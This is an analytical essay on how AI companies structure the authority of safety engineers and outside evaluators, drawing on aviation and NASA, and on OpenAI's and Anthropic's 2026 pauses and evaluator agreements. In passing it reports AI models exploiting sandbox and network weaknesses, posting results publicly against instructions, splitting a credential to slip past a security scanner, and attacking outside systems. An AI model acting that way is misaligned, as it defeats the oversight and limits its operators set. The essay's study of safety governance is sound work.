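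The manager who controls the schedule therefore has to give up some of the project's resources. Ali's interviewees usually had to ask product managers for time and sometimes for money from the project's budget, for example to relabel a biased data set. In Madaio's study, a participant said that when a team is overloaded, "the first things to go are the ones that aren't official processes". Another called it "magic" when a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics, because someone with authority had finally asked for it.

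A product manager can do something similar on a smaller scale by postponing features to make room for the safety tasks in the sprint, as the email team did. The safety manager should give something up in return, perhaps by dropping the least useful old test whenever the safety engineer adds a new one, or by lending a second safety engineer in the week when the first has found more faults than the builders can repair.

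## Reporting lines and the power to stop a release

A product manager who makes room in the sprint for safety tests may still want to release a product that fails them. Suppose the email agent is due to launch on Thursday, the safety engineer wants another week, and the product manager disagrees. The outcome depends on the power the company has given the engineer and on whether the engineer is willing to use it.

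### How an embedded engineer loses independence

By this point the safety engineer has spent months with the builders and shares their goal of releasing an agent that customers like. If the whole team gets a bonus for launching in March, so does the engineer. Even if nobody asks them to lower their standards, they may start to read an ambiguous test result the way the rest of the team does.

If the product manager also decides on promotions, raising an objection may hurt the engineer's career. The engineer can't know in advance whether the manager will be fair, and a manager who rewards "teamwork" can unknowingly penalise someone for delaying a launch. Giving promotion decisions to a safety manager removes much of this pressure, but some will return if the safety manager asks the product manager how the engineer is doing, as a sensible manager would.

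A safety reporting line doesn't help when the engineer has to review work they helped design. The engineer asked for the confirmation step at sprint planning and probably advised on how it should work. To reject the agent because the step is inadequate, they would have to admit that their own advice was poor. Accountants call this a self-review threat, and their professional rules limit when auditors can check accounts they helped prepare. The problem grows as safety engineers become better embedded in product teams, because an engineer who joins early influences more of the design.

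### Advice, sign-off, stop authority and escalation

When a company describes its safety staff as "involved in" launch decisions, they could have any of four powers.

- With advice, the engineer gives an opinion and the product manager may ignore it.
- With required sign-off, the launch can't go ahead until the engineer approves it.
- With stop authority, the engineer can halt work that has already started, such as a training run or a live product, without first getting anyone's agreement.
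- With a right to escalate, the engineer can take the disagreement to somebody senior to both sides. This is worth little unless the launch waits for the answer.

Sign-off can't help if the agent starts leaking passwords after release, so the engineer also needs the authority to switch off sending that same afternoon. If the engineer is unsure whether the agent's replies sound too much like the user, stopping everything would be excessive, and escalation is probably enough.

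Required sign-off before a launch concentrates the pressure on one person, though it can seem like the strongest protection. A launch-blocking test relieves some of that pressure because the company chose the threshold before anyone had a launch to defend.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking for it. At Boeing, these employees work among the engineers whose designs they assess. Boeing pays them, but they are supposed to apply the FAA's standards.

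Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on its investigation, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites a 2016 Boeing survey. Of the employees surveyed who acted for the FAA, 39% had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a fault in the software later involved in both crashes. Employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result and did not pass it on.

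The survey shows that many employees felt pressure, but not how often they gave in and approved something they shouldn't have. There is also no matching figure for the FAA's own inspectors, who may feel pressure from manufacturers and politicians. The surveyed employees had formal authority and the backing of a federal regulator, yet nearly three in ten were afraid to report pressure. A safety engineer at an AI company who has sign-off authority but no regulator's backing could easily feel more exposed.

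Boeing later changed how it managed these employees. An expert panel ordered by Congress reviewed the new arrangement and concluded in February 2024 that it had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, and that Boeing was now telling staff clearly that these employees were independent. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that determines whom the company furloughs first. This is good evidence that reporting lines matter, but that changing them is not enough. An AI company that moves its embedded engineers under a head of safety should also check who writes their performance reviews and who chooses people for redundancy.

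### Columbia and the case for a separate technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck its left wing during the launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers never obtained them. Foam had hit shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

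According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003), NASA's safety staff attended the important meetings during the flight, where they could learn about the danger, but they were passive and gave engineers no channel for their doubts. They also depended for funding on the programme they were supposed to check, which left them little power to act.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or cost. The authority would control the technical requirements, and only it could waive them. It would also analyse hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. The power to decide what counts as an anomaly may be the most important of these, because once a programme has classified foam strikes as routine, nobody has to ask for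 a waiver.

This is much stricter than Microsoft's agile security rules, under which a team's own champion might approve a two-week exception. The equivalent on the email team would be to remove the product manager's power to classify a leaked password as an "improvement" for the next sprint.

The board did not claim that independence would be enough, and the next flight showed that it wasn't. In July 2005, after NASA had reorganised its engineering oversight, a large piece of foam came off Discovery's fuel tank during launch and happened to miss the shuttle. An independent authority could insist on a repair, but NASA still didn't know how to keep all the foam on.

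### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Boeing can't deliver a new type of airliner without the FAA's certificate, so the Boeing employees who act for the FAA get their power from the law. An AI safety engineer's power to stop a release normally comes from the company, which can change it by issuing a memo.

Aviation and spaceflight also have detailed requirements. NASA had a written rule that nothing should hit the shuttle, so a separate authority could have refused to waive it. A rule for how much a chatbot may flatter people is much harder to write, and an authority in charge of vague requirements will spend its time arguing about what they mean.

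Boeing takes years to certify an airliner, while an AI company may change a model several times in a quarter. If a separate authority needs two months to review each change, the company will either stop improving its products or, more likely, stop seeking the authority's approval. AI companies can also usually withdraw a bad model, whereas nobody could recall the shuttle Columbia after launch. Withdrawal helps when a model flatters users, but it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models attacked before any release.

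The personal pressures may be different too. Many AI safety engineers could find another job quickly, often at a competitor, so losing their current one is less frightening. But they may own company shares that would be worth far more after a successful launch. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

### The three lines model

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023) adapts a method that banks and other companies use to divide responsibility for risk. In an AI company, the research and product teams are responsible for the risks their work creates. A separate risk function advises them, monitors them and challenges their decisions. Internal auditors, who report to the board, check whether both groups are doing their jobs.

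Under this model, the email team's product manager is responsible for the risk that the agent leaks a password, and can't blame the safety engineer for missing it. The safety department decides whether the agent has passed its tests. The internal auditors, who don't retest the agent, might take 20 launches from the past year and check whether each team ran its tests, who approved the exceptions, and what happened to the people who objected.

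An embedded safety engineer fits awkwardly into the model, because it has builders design the confirmation step and the risk function judge it. The simplest solution is to let the engineer help the builders freely and give the release decision to a colleague in the safety department who has never worked on the agent.

Schuett argues that the model could help companies find risks that nobody covers and give boards information that doesn't come only from management. Both benefits are plausible, but he is proposing the model for AI companies and reports no trial of it. Banks had versions of it before the 2008 financial crisis, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to the risk function.

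### Embedding with a separate final review

A made-up example shows why a company might want both an embedded engineer and an outside reviewer. Suppose the engineer notices 90% of serious faults but, because of the pressures described above, insists on a repair in only 60% of those cases. The team then repairs 54% of its serious faults. The reviewer knows the product less well and notices only 60% of them, but insists on a repair 95% of the time, so 57% are repaired. If the company uses both and their judgements are independent, about 20% of serious faults go unrepaired. If a safety manager also takes over decisions about the engineer's pay and promotion, and the engineer then insists 95% of the time, that falls to about 6%.

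Assuming the two reviews are independent is optimistic. A reviewer who reads only the engineer's summary will miss whatever the engineer left out, so the second review will add little to the first. The reviewer should see the raw results, choose at least some of the tests, and receive a list of the engineer's unresolved objections, which takes almost no work to provide.

The final review also takes time, and it was the main source of delay in the earlier model. To save some time, the reviewer could repeat only a small sample of the engineer's tests and spend the remaining days looking for faults the team had not considered. The same separation would suit exit criteria like Anthropic's.

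### What the EU code asks for

Companies can sign the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers the most capable models and divides responsibility much as Schuett does. Signatories must define who oversees the risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the people managing them, and who provides assurance that the process works.

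A company is presumed to have fulfilled this duty if it meets certain conditions. For example, a board committee provides oversight, and executives such as the head of research or head of product own the risks. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research or product development.

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. If Glaese held the monitoring role, that condition would make it difficult for OpenAI to rely on the presumption. OpenAI could give the role to somebody else or comply in another way, so the structure isn't evidence of a breach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for models under the AI Act, lists consultation with internal and external experts among the sources for the company's risk assessments.

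Under the code, signatories should also give the staff who assess risks enough independence to be unbiased, avoid incentives for excessive risk-taking, and not retaliate against workers who take concerns about these risks to the authorities. They must have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. Signatories must also decide whether the risks are acceptable before going ahead. But the code doesn't require them to give any individual engineer the authority to stop a release, so a company could follow all of it and still allow the email team's engineer only to advise.

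### OpenAI's reviews between stages

Under OpenAI's published system as of November 2026, a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and another before it is released to customers. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. In principle this puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, whereas many ethics workers at other technology companies found that it fell on them.

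Reviewing a model before internal use is especially valuable because employees may connect it to the company's code and messages months before a customer sees it.

It is less clear who can stop a release. OpenAI said in November that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, so some presumably never reach it. The group can also only advise, although a leader who rejected its advice and turned out to be wrong would find that decision hard to defend. OpenAI's April 2025 framework does limit the leaders' choices on paper. They may not deploy a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous area until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and "Critical" capabilities also require safeguards during development.

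The board's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reports that OpenAI agreed in 2024 that the committee, alongside the full board, could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. Its members at the time were a professor of machine learning, the head of Quora, a retired general and a former Sony executive. Builders have little influence over them, but they learn about evaluations from briefings by OpenAI's leaders. A junior engineer's objection will reach them only if somebody passes it on, so a right to escalate is of little use unless it extends to the committee.

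### The pauses of 2026 and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI stopped or held back important work several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest case, in which employees were trying out a model that could work on its own for very long periods. They told it to post some results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted them publicly on GitHub. Another time, the model split a login credential in two to get it past a security scanner.

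OpenAI paused access, turned these failures into new tests and built a monitor that can interrupt the model when a whole sequence of actions looks suspicious. It then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access only after these checks. This is roughly how a stop should work, although OpenAI evaluated its own fix.

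Larger stops followed the attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a badly configured part of the network and got limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

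These cases show that OpenAI can stop expensive work, and they count against the claim that safety never takes priority over the schedule there. But outsiders can't tell which reporting line was responsible, because the company published the outcomes without the arguments that led to them. An embedded engineer may have refused to continue, the safety department may have insisted, or the chief executive may have decided alone after bad press.

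Most of these pauses also came after a model had done something alarming, when continuing would have been hard to defend. GPT-6.1 Astra is the most encouraging case because OpenAI held the model back before customers had it. But even there, how much power safety staff have depends on how many other requests for delay failed. Four stops would be strong evidence of their power if they had asked for four, but much weaker evidence if they had asked for forty.

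California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a November 2026 lawsuit that 80 incidents at OpenAI showed a "loss of control" and that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them. A published record of who proposed each pause, who opposed it and how long the decision took would be better evidence for either side.

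OpenAI's "Control Room" can halt further model output from research jobs within 35 seconds of a command, IT之家 reports. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so builders don't have to remember to add a shutdown mechanism to each project. Whether it helps a worried safety engineer depends on who is allowed to give the command.

### The promise to let outsiders in

Outside evaluators avoid some of an embedded employee's problems, because the company doesn't decide their promotions and they didn't design its products. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to host such evaluators inside the company. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access".

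Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its plan to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The company admits that the parallel is imperfect. One important difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own examiners, unlike banks.

In June, the evaluation group METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Amodei later promised publication "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One proposal was to have lab employees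 watch the evaluators at work, which would probably discourage frank conversations.

Anthropic said this description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators already known to it controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said it removed only confidential information. But a detail about how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous.

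### What Anthropic granted

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

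METR's six-person team is separated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also leaves the team with fewer people to consult. Its members will spend their working days among Anthropic's staff and could come to share the staff's assumptions, much as an embedded employee does. METR could reduce this risk by replacing some of the team every few months.

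METR has a separate agreement to investigate the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are more generous than those for METR's first look at the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the outside investigators initially got two days at OpenAI and eventually six, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents whose judgement they considered worse than a person's.

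Anthropic gives its evaluators three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit, has the lowest. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, and needs the company's approval to publish.

### Who pays the evaluators

METR notes in *Featured Research* that it accepts no payment for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. METR still depends on the companies, because it couldn't study unreleased models if they stopped cooperating.

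Anthropic directly pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic also run a joint business group, and that each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess, and Accenture seems to be the kind of case they had in mind. A harsh report could damage a partnership worth far more than the evaluation, much as a Boeing employee's objection could affect their salary.

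Anthropic has also discussed trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. Self-funding would remove one conflict of interest, but few nonprofits can afford to keep six experts inside a lab for months, so the company might end up with fewer evaluators.

### What OpenAI granted

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. METR reported on 22 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI redacted some of the findings, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

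The agreements of 16 November are larger, but each covers a specific question. The table shows their main terms, which thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects from the announcements.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may withhold or redact confidential information |
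| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

These investigations are useful and the groups behind them are capable, but thezvi notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In Schuett's model, that is the internal auditor's job. If outsiders could read the records of the stage reviews and the 2026 pauses, they might be able to tell which reporting line had stopped the work.

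Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may not demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter, as Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts an assessor, the assessor has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

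An outside assessor could be a valuable last resort for an embedded safety engineer who has lost an argument with a product manager, but these terms make that difficult because the engineer can't speak privately. A recent dispute may also discourage cautious employees from answering an assessor's questions, whichever side is right. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, after examining their contacts with an outside safety researcher. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In a statement quoted by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI insisted that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this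 and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

By early December Apollo's own head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI was not providing the access it had promised and had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "part of" one model's training. Mark Chen of OpenAI replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still going on. He said the assessors had the company's largest training run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. That makes it hard to judge who is being unreasonable. Apollo's agreement allows it to list the questions it couldn't assess, and that list may be the most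 informative part of its reports.
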